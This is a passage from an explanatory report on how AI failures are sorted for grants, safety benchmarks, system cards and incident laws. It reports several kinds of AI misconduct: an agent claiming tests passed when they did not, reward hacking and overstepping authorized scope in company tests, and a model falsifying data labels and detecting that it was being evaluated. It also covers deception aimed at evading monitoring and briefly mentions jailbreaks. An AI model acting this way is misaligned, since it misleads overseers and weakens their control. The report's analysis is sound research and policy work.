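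If a stranger's planted instruction had caused the coding agent's false report of passing tests, the case would be closer to the security research that the funder ranked lower. The agent would fit the criterion only if it had the correct record, claimed a pass anyway, and did so again in different situations. To show this, an applicant would need something like Xu and colleagues' paired tasks.

This means somebody has to diagnose a failure before it becomes eligible. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for some of that diagnosis. One of its sample projects would take known cases in which models seemed to deceive their supervisors without prompting, change parts of the input to see what triggered the behavior, and examine whether the models were persistent or "just role-playing". But this project starts from failures that already look like deception. In this area, at least, it was hard to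 get money to find out whether an apparent blunder had a motive behind it. A study of that question might still have been funded, because Open Philanthropy expected to make some grants outside its 21 areas and had a separate call for work on evaluating capabilities.

Open Philanthropy gave a different argument for the same criterion in another area, on alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on attacks that work against it). There it only preferred work on competent violations, because they might be easier to rule out than a broader set of failures that includes hallucination. If models kept hallucinating as they became more capable, the funder would lose its reason for expecting companies to solve the problem, but it could still prefer competent violations because researchers had a better chance of preventing them.

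It is harder to tell which projects the funder supported under the criterion. In December 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reported a grant of $412,500 over two years for work to make AI agents "safer and more reliable". The subject matches the funder's interest in agents, but the grant may not have come from the 2025 call, and an agent can become more reliable just by making fewer blunders.

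Later material gives only a rough idea of whether funders have kept to the criterion. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving's website still described the jailbreak area as a search for "competent, goal-directed behavior", but the call had closed, and the funder has added a note to the detailed guide that some of it may be outdated. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, used broader language. According to the listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, it invited research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems, and offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another. A study of hallucination could fit that description if the applicant showed that the risk was serious.

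### Testing whether a failure fades with scale

Researchers can partly test Open Philanthropy's forecast about incompetent failures by checking whether more capable models also do better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for a large set of benchmarks. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. The title refers to presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety.

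Their method has five steps:

1. They collected the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks in a table *B*, the benchmark matrix, where *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*. They used twelve benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
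3. They computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models, and for 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not yet had training to follow instructions.
4. They multiplied each model's scores by these weights and added them up: Capabilities Scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.
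5. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, reversed its scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores.

The Spearman correlation compares rankings. If *m* models are ranked without ties and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)). For example, suppose three models rank first, second and third on capability, but second, first and third on safety. The sum of *d*² is 2, so the correlation is 50%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%.

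For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The average correlation between pairs of their capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. On this basis, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability.

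The table gives some of the results for chat models. The last column applies the competent-violation criterion to each failure. This is an interpretation, since the funder did not classify these benchmarks.

| Failure and benchmark | Correlation between capability and safety | Would it be a competent violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% | No, the model is mistaken |
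| Poor calibration, measured by Brier score | 95.5% (with accuracy) | No, the model pursues no goal |
| Poor calibration, measured by calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) | No, the model pursues no goal |
| Social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% | Usually not |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | Doubtful, since one flattering answer is weak evidence of a goal |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a jailbreak (three sets of attacks) | −28.4% to −42.8% | Only if the model goes on to pursue the harmful goal competently |
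| Ethical violations in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −53.0% | Closest to the criterion, because the agent acts over many steps |

The negative figure for sycophancy means that the more capable models in this sample flattered users more. More capable models were also, if anything, slightly less resistant to jailbreaks. Researchers still disagree about whether such robustness work is worth funding. Ren and colleagues also estimated the computation used to train 21 of the chat models, using 6 × training tokens × parameters where developers had not published a figure. Training computation predicted TruthfulQA scores about as well as the capabilities score did, with a correlation of 83.1%.

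These results only partly support the expectation that incompetent failures will fade. Models that repeat popular misconceptions, overstate their certainty or produce stereotypes have no hidden aim. The more capable models repeated misconceptions less, but calibration error and stereotyping were only weakly related to accuracy. An incompetent failure may therefore persist as models improve, for example because it comes from the training data or from what human raters reward.

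The low correlations are especially uncertain. With 26 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −20% to 55% for the calibration error result, compared with 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA. Both intervals assume that the models are independent, but many belong to the same families and share training methods. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that TruthfulQA scores follow capability than that calibration error does not. The figures also describe older systems from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first generations of Mistral and Gemma.

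Ren and colleagues argue that reasoning alone is a poor way to predict how a safety benchmark correlates with general capability. Among tests of adversarial robustness, AdvGLUE, which adds typos and paraphrases to ordinary language questions, had a correlation of 65.5%, while the jailbreak sets all had negative correlations. Within the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation was −37.3% for questions whose context leaves the answer open and 76.8% for questions whose context settles it. Ren and colleagues therefore propose defining AI safety research by goals that are measurably separable from general capability. Under that definition, whether a study of bias counts as safety research could depend on which part of BBQ it used.

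### How the metric changes the diagnosis

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The study's two measures of it gave almost opposite results, which shows how the choice of metric can make a problem look like one that companies will probably solve anyway.

Let *c* be the confidence a model states, and let *p*(*c*) be the share of answers that are right among those given with that confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues show that it splits into two parts:

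Brier score = E[(*p*(*c*) − *c*)²] + E[*p*(*c*)(1 − *p*(*c*))]

The square root of the first part is the root mean squared calibration error, or calibration error for short. The second part is the refinement term, which shrinks as a model becomes highly accurate.

Suppose model X always outputs 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while model Y always outputs 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time.

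| | Stated confidence | Share right | First part | Second part | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model Y | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Y has a much better Brier score, but X has no calibration error. X is less accurate, but its confidence matches how often it is right, whereas Y is overconfident and gives ten wrong answers in every hundred with 100% confidence.

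The choice also affects what kind of work looks worthwhile. A research team that taught Y to say 90% instead of 100% would remove its overconfidence completely, but would improve its Brier score only from 0.10 to 0.09. If Y's developer instead raised its accuracy to 95% and left it just as certain, the score would improve to 0.05. A funder who looked only at Brier scores could easily conclude that better models would solve the problem and that a grant for calibration research would achieve little.

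Calibration error has its own weaknesses. Model X gets a perfect score by giving the same confidence for every answer, so its users can't tell which 40% are wrong. The metric also doesn't always separate capability cleanly from calibration. When a model always claims certainty, its calibration error equals its error rate, so learning more lowers both. Raising Y's accuracy from 90% to 95%, for example, would halve its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.05.

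Ren and colleagues recommend calibration error for comparing different models, but accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration techniques on one model, where accuracy may stay roughly constant. They found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. This suggests that some of the error comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat model, although this comparison alone can't show which part of that training is responsible.

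### From the test to funding rules

The Center for AI Safety had already built a similar idea into a competition. SafeBench, which Schmidt Sciences supported, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. It opened on 25 March 2024, a few months before the study appeared, and closed on 25 February 2025. Its guidelines required entries to distinguish clearly between safety and capabilities, so that the prizes would encourage progress on safety but not general advances. Open Philanthropy listed SafeBench among other funding its applicants might consider.

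An entrant could try to meet the SafeBench requirement with a good verbal argument, but Ren and colleagues want the designers of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. They also advise researchers to spend less effort on problems that larger models will probably solve and more on those that will remain or get worse. This would change funding decisions considerably. For example, a proposal to raise TruthfulQA scores would look weak, while one to reduce sycophancy would look strong.

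One view is that a successful safety technique may be one that ties a safety property to scale, so that later models improve on it automatically. If a widely used training method made resistance to attacks rise with capability, researchers could move on to other problems. A high correlation between resistance and capability would then be a sign that safety research had succeeded, so a funder would have to know how the correlation arose before deciding whether earlier grants had been wasted.

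Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. A benchmark can also have a high correlation even if its scores barely rise as models improve, because a Spearman correlation uses only the ranking. If the best model beat the worst by half a point, the correlation could still be 100%. So they also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score rises with capability, and they regard a benchmark with both a high correlation and a high slope as the easiest to misuse.

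Grant-makers can influence the labels as well as respond to them. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work because it appeals to grant-makers. A correlation requirement would make this harder, but applicants could still choose whichever measure gave the lowest correlation, as the two versions of calibration show. The competent-violation criterion could similarly tempt applicants to describe an agent's blunders as the pursuit of a goal. Grant-makers could reasonably guard against this by asking applicants what result would convince them that the agent had made a mistake.

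### Two funds at the UK AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute has run two grant programs that divide the subject differently. The larger is the Alignment Project. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asked applicants to the project to address either how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they may attempt to, or how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

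Both questions are about what a system attempts, so the Alignment Project's focus is similar to Open Philanthropy's criterion. An agent that loses track of its test results is not attempting anything that threatens collective security. However, the Institute did not exclude whole kinds of failure on the grounds that better models would probably fix them. It also said it would consider projects on these questions that addressed problems it had not listed.

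The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 7.5% of the total. It judged the initial applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. New partners raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it, so some of the companies whose models fail are helping to pay outside researchers to study alignment.

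The funded projects are hard to sort into one category. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system that tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, partly to help a model tell fact from opinion. This could reduce false statements, which Open Philanthropy might have treated as incompetent failures, but the AI Security Institute presents it as a way to make AI systems easier to supervise and less manipulative. Another project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, tests a more predictable method of training models. The researchers want to know whether this predictability lets them steer training towards aligned behavior, but they will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance. Either project might improve capability, and the correlation test would be useful for finding out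 whether it produced a separate gain in safety.

The Challenge Fund is smaller and emphasizes security more. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, it had £5 million for subjects critical to national security, such as the misuse of AI. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives a range of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund would pay for 25 to 100 projects. The Institute mentioned attackers who manipulate AI systems or bypass their safeguards, and failures that could disrupt financial markets, healthcare or energy grids.

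The fund covered more than security research from the start. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists the fund's four priorities as safeguards against misuse, protocols for controlling AI systems, alignment with human intentions, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. A researcher who studied agents that misreport their work could have applied under alignment, and one who studied planted instructions could have applied under safeguards. The same fund could then have paid for work on both failures, even though separate teams might handle them inside a company.

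The AI Security Institute also used a different test of whether a grant would make a difference. In *AISI Challenge Fund*, it asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", whereas Open Philanthropy had asked whether the failure would disappear anyway. The Institute's test is easier to apply to a particular laboratory because it doesn't require a forecast about AI development, but it depends heavily on what the applicant says. A project on hallucination could pass the Institute's test and fail Open Philanthropy's.

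Neither program is open now. The Challenge Fund's closing date was 1 August 2025 (AI Security Institute, 2025). The government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026 when it announced the project's 60 grants on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Institute has since said in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This affects who owns a failure, because a company team can keep working on it for years, whereas a grant program may own it only until the round ends.

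### Should grants leave alone what companies will fix?

Grant-makers have a strong but limited argument for leaving such failures alone. They have little money compared with the companies that build the models, and those companies already want their products to make fewer mistakes. Coefficient Giving appears to weigh this systematically. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements with the funder's technical safety staff, says that participants may assess potential projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness means how little others are doing about a problem, and it matters because an extra dollar tends to achieve more where little has been spent.

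A grant-maker should sometimes fund work on the less harmful of two failures, because companies may soon fix the more harmful one anyway. Suppose that one failure causes 10 units of harm a year and that companies will fix it in two years without help. A grant that brings the fix forward by six months prevents 5 units of harm. A second failure causes only 2 units a year, but without a grant nobody will fix it for ten years. A grant that leads to a fix after two years prevents 16 units.

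The result depends on when companies would fix the more harmful failure without a grant. If they would take six years, and a grant could produce the fix after two, the grant would prevent 40 units of harm. Grant-makers can't get that date from the expectation that incompetent failures will "resolve over time", or from a high correlation between a benchmark and capability.

A correlation is also a poor forecast because the relationship can change, and Ren and colleagues compared models with one another without following a property through successive generations. They suggest the relationship did change for ANLI and ImageNet-A, two collections of difficult examples that may once have measured something distinct but later tracked general performance. Members of the group have also said that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and that sycophancy might follow the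 same path. If so, the sycophancy result of −66.8% would be a bad reason to assume that the problem will always grow. A failure that has been shrinking may also stop shrinking in later models.

Harm may not fall even if a benchmark score keeps improving. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% examine only risks their designers defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of cases with a good or bad outcome, which ignores how serious each case is. They argue that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. They also show that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk after accounting for how often the dangerous situation arises in practice.

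A newer model can have a lower error rate and still give more false answers if it answers many more questions. A model that gives false answers to 10% of a million medical questions produces 100,000 of them. If a better model gives false answers to 2% of ten million, it produces 200,000. The newer model is more reliable, and a capability team could count that as a success, but more people would receive false medical information. Whether this is a reason for a grant depends on what the money could do. A grant-maker could hardly speed up the training of the next model, but it could pay for a study of which patients act on false answers, a question the company may have little reason to investigate.

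Yu and colleagues recommend the opposite of Ren and colleagues for some failures. They want researchers to treat familiar machine-learning problems, such as a model's loss of accuracy on data unlike its training data, as safety concerns, because the new label would motivate stronger standards of evaluation and oversight. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ren and colleagues mainly advise on where to look for new techniques, while Yu and colleagues address what evaluators should check before people rely on a system. A funder could reasonably refuse to pay for general accuracy research and still pay for tests that show when a system is too inaccurate for a hospital.

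A single category, such as hallucination, can contain both failures that will fade as models improve and failures that won't. A model may invent a date because it never learned the right one, and more knowledge would help with that. It may also invent a date because its training rewarded a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. A more capable model could keep that habit, though it would guess less often. Open Philanthropy excluded both kinds from its jailbreak area when it excluded cases where models merely hallucinate, although its reason applies clearly only to the first.

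A grant-maker could fund a small diagnostic study before deciding whether to fund work on a whole category of failures. The researchers would take a sample of failures, give the model the missing information, and see which failures disappeared. They would repeat the test on several generations of models, using the same questions and a metric that does not improve just because the models know more. If a type of failure disappears when the model has the information and becomes rarer with each generation, the grant-maker could leave it to the AI companies. It could then consider funding work on the rest.

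## What must be reported, and to whom

A company may have to report a failure that nobody has the job of fixing. Some reporting follows from company policy, such as the system card a developer publishes with a new model, and some from law. In both cases, definitions determine which chapter a failure is reported in or which authority receives the report, and a failure that fits no definition may go unreported even if it hurts someone.

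### Where system cards put the same failure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what OpenAI called its most capable model at release. Anthropic has reorganized its cards over time, from the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and then the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Google publishes shorter model cards, such as *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, and addresses severe risks separately under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic's counterpart to that framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

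The table shows where each company puts four kinds of failure. The newer cards for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon may be laid out differently.

| Failure | Company | Where it appears | Measure | Bearing on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | OpenAI | Its own chapter (7) | Share of answers with a factual error | No threshold in the chapter; OpenAI said in 2025 that it could block a launch |
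| Hallucination | Anthropic | Honesty tests, apart from the alignment assessment (Opus 4.6) | Honesty scores | Outside the RSP |
| Hallucination | Google | "Known Limitations" | General warning | Outside the framework |
| Jailbreak | OpenAI | Robustness (5) | Share of attacks resisted, once and over repeated attempts | Supports the safeguards against misuse |
| Jailbreak | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations (Opus 5.5) | Severity of the jailbreaks found | Led to a wider safety margin |
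| Jailbreak | Google | "Known Limitations" | Statement that resistance is improving | Connected to the framework's safeguards |
| Reward hacking | OpenAI | Alignment (8) | Automatic flags in simulated coding work | Part of the overall judgment on alignment |
| Reward hacking | Anthropic | Its own chapter (Opus 4.1) | Dedicated tests | Outside the RSP unless it amounts to severe misalignment |
| Reward hacking | Google | No domain of its own in the framework | None specific to it | Only through the misalignment domain |
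| Unauthorized actions | OpenAI | Alignment (8) | Share of runs in which the agent oversteps | A reason OpenAI gives for release; can block internal use |
| Unauthorized actions | Anthropic | Alignment tests and the RSP | Test results and an overall risk rating | Yes, through the rating |
| Unauthorized actions | Google | Misalignment domain of the framework | Exploratory | Possible, through the framework |

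OpenAI's card alone can count a false medical answer in three places. Chapter 6 scores the model's answers to health questions. Chapter 7 takes ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error, and counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Chapter 8 includes a test in which the model needs a search tool that isn't working, and OpenAI counts the answers that don't mention the failure. An invented answer in that test counts against the model's honesty with users, so the same false sentence can be treated as a hallucination in Chapter 7 and as a sign of misalignment in Chapter 8.

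This is a defensible way to divide the subject, because the search test rules out one innocent explanation: the model has evidence that it could not search, so it could have said so. But the numbers in the different chapters can't be combined to show how often Astra invents things. OpenAI chose the conversations in chapter 7 because earlier models had done badly on them, and warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The set also leaves out mistakes that no user noticed, which may be more dangerous.

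The companies also classify failures caused by hostile input differently. OpenAI puts jailbreaks and prompt injection together under robustness. Anthropic discusses prompt injection under agentic safety and, for Opus 5.5, jailbreaks alongside its cyber safeguards. The measures differ too. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that a model resists, including a version in which the model fails if any one of *n* attempts succeeds. On that version, a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist all 15 in a series only 86% of the time. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which describes the worst case and can't be compared with a percentage.

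OpenAI measures reward hacking partly by replaying real coding tasks. It had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. The models worked in a simulated environment, and a monitoring model flagged misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Low-level flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, with declines in categories including reward hacking, deception and "concealed uncertainty". Concealed uncertainty overlaps with what would be called poor calibration in other cards.

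### What the cards reveal about release decisions

It is harder to establish whether any of these numbers could have stopped a release. When OpenAI opened a website for its safety results in 2025, including hallucination rates, it described them as "one part of our decision-making", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, which leaves open how large a part they play. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that readers should be able to trace a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to a safeguard and finally to the remaining risk. Where one of these links is missing, readers get the company's judgment but can only partly trace it to a decision.

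The chain is clearest for unauthorized actions. OpenAI now requires its strongest models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them widely, and it cites Astra's better results on such tests as a reason for releasing it. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety checks at every stage from research to public release. Holding back a launch over behavior is some evidence that OpenAI is keeping the promise it made after the sycophancy rollback, though outsiders can't tell from it what hallucination rate, if any, would also stop a launch.

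In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In the earlier card for Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed its rating of this risk to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents also seem to have affected what Anthropic measures, since its November 2026 card has a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, the sites from which programmers download shared code.

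Good results can be inconclusive even where the link is clear. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for strategic deception and found little of it. But Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

### How a tracked category triggers safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

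OpenAI assessed Astra's biological capability with four tests of the practical laboratory skills a novice would need. Each test has an indicative threshold based on expert performance. On 322 virology questions, for example, the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so as a precaution OpenAI treated its biological capability as High.

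One of the three depended on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra answered 63.33% of 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge correctly, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, and the score rose to 90%, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. OpenAI treats a refusal of a dangerous request as a success in the robustness chapter, but as evidence of a dangerous ability here. Both make sense, since the robustness chapter measures what the model tends to do, and this one estimates what it could do if somebody got past its training.

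Once a model crosses a threshold, the framework requires safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the Critical rating in cybersecurity means the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model, restricted access to them, and isolated the systems it runs on. It also monitored all use of the model with tools and set up a way to alert people who can stop the work.

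Some of these measures guard against the model itself, yet misalignment isn't one of OpenAI's tracked categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. An agent that often deceived its developer but was poor at hacking would therefore not trigger them. This makes some sense because a deceptive agent with few abilities can do less damage, but it also means that a capability rating determines whether the framework requires a response to an alignment failure.

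Anthropic and Google treat misalignment more directly. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic assessed three areas under its RSP: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. Google's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an updated post that in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to its existing Critical Capability Levels.

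Outsiders can dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration in its research. After the release of Mythos 5.2, the blogger thezvi objected to a similar conclusion. The post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times and perhaps as much as 3 times. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, so it doesn't refute Anthropic. But 1.9 is close enough to 2 that the choice of method could decide which safeguards apply.

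According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. Its framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk of false medical answers is plausible and measurable, but such answers harm one person at a time. Even a model that gave 200,000 of them a year would have trouble meeting the criteria, because the harm would accumulate slowly and people could correct part of it.

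Other company rules determine what happens to a failure outside the list. Google DeepMind leaves less severe risks to Google's other responsibility practices. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves each model release, and automated systems and people watch for problems afterwards. Hallucination could delay a launch there, but outsiders can't identify a score that would. OpenAI's list may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

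### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of tracked risks shows what changes when a company drops a category. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower in every category after safeguards. GPT-4o's highest rating was a Medium, for persuasion.

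In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that persuasion risks don't meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes this reason and rejects it. OpenAI said it would handle these risks through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected and that one AI policy researcher thought OpenAI was changing its approach.

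So people at OpenAI still work on persuasion. Those who train models work on what a model says by default, and investigators look for influence operations. But this work starts when somebody breaks a rule. Under the old framework, OpenAI had to measure how persuasive each new model was before release, even if no user had yet abused it, and a high enough result would have blocked the launch. OpenAI may be right that society will have to deal with much of the problem, but its argument is about which risks belong in the framework. It doesn't explain why the replacement has no comparable threshold.

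Google's framework still includes harmful manipulation, so the same ability can trigger safeguards at Google but not at OpenAI. European rules for the most powerful models also limit how far OpenAI can change its handling of harmful manipulation, because they name it as a risk that developers must assess.

### When a failure becomes a legal incident

Until recently, much of this reporting was voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish what its models could and could not do. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April 2025 that the card was on the way, but had not published it a week later.

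California has since made part of this compulsory through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risk. The required contents do not include hallucination rates, so a developer could leave them out of its card and still comply.

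SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such behavior don't count.

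A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The European Union's AI Act instead defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must report such incidents without undue delay. A code of practice from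 July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, gives more detailed deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the Act.

The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists model properties that may cause such risks, including misalignment with human intent, poor reliability and a tendency to hallucinate. A developer can't leave hallucination out of its risk assessment by calling it a capability problem, although the developer may still conclude that the risk is small.

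New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that defined safety incidents more broadly than California does, so that a model's autonomous behavior could count if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended text largely follows California's definition but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

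The table shows how the three laws apply to a harmful made-up answer, a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a weapon, and an agent that deceives its developer.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
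| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| A chatbot invents a drug dose and the patient dies | Yes, within 10 days | No | No |
| A jailbreak yields weapons help, but nobody comes to harm | No | No | No |
| The same help leads to an attack that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent deceives its developer to get around monitoring, without causing injury or damage | Usually no | Yes, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk outside such an evaluation | As in California |

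Under the European definition, the label doesn't affect whether the invented dose must be reported, so it makes no difference if the model lacked the knowledge, guessed because training rewarded guessing, or obeyed planted text. But the developer has to learn of the death and have reason to suspect that its model contributed, and a patient's family may never mention the chatbot to anyone. The deadline runs only from when the company becomes aware.

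None of the three laws requires anyone to report the jailbreak as an incident until harm follows, even though the model gave a stranger expert help with a biological weapon. In Europe the developer must still reassess the risk if it learns that its safeguards are weaker than it thought, and in California it must still follow its own published framework. The gap is understandable, because testers find jailbreaks constantly and reports of minor ones could overwhelm an authority. But the reports will come too late to prevent the worst cases unless companies voluntarily disclose serious jailbreaks, for example through their reward programs for outside researchers.

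Deception is the one kind of failure where the label can decide whether a company must report it. Most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident depends on injury or large-scale harm, but the part on deception doesn't, so the company must decide whether a model deceived its developer or made a mistake. The payment-form agent from the first section would not qualify even if it lied, because it misled a customer about a test and posed no catastrophic risk. Most of the deception in system cards would not qualify either. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task and sometimes repeated the false claims to a person afterwards. Apollo was testing for such behavior, so the law's exception for evaluations probably applies.

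That exception is sensible, because without it a developer would have a reason not to test for deception. But it leaves room for argument when an agent misbehaves during a test of something else. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which was not designed to elicit deception. The break-in alone doesn't show whether they deceived OpenAI to subvert its monitoring, or whether any such deception materially raised catastrophic risk. A company will find it easier to answer no to these questions if it has no agreed test for telling deception from error.

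California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so the state may learn of a danger that never becomes an incident. The public may not learn of it, because the law exempts these reports from ordinary public-records requests.

### False statements about people

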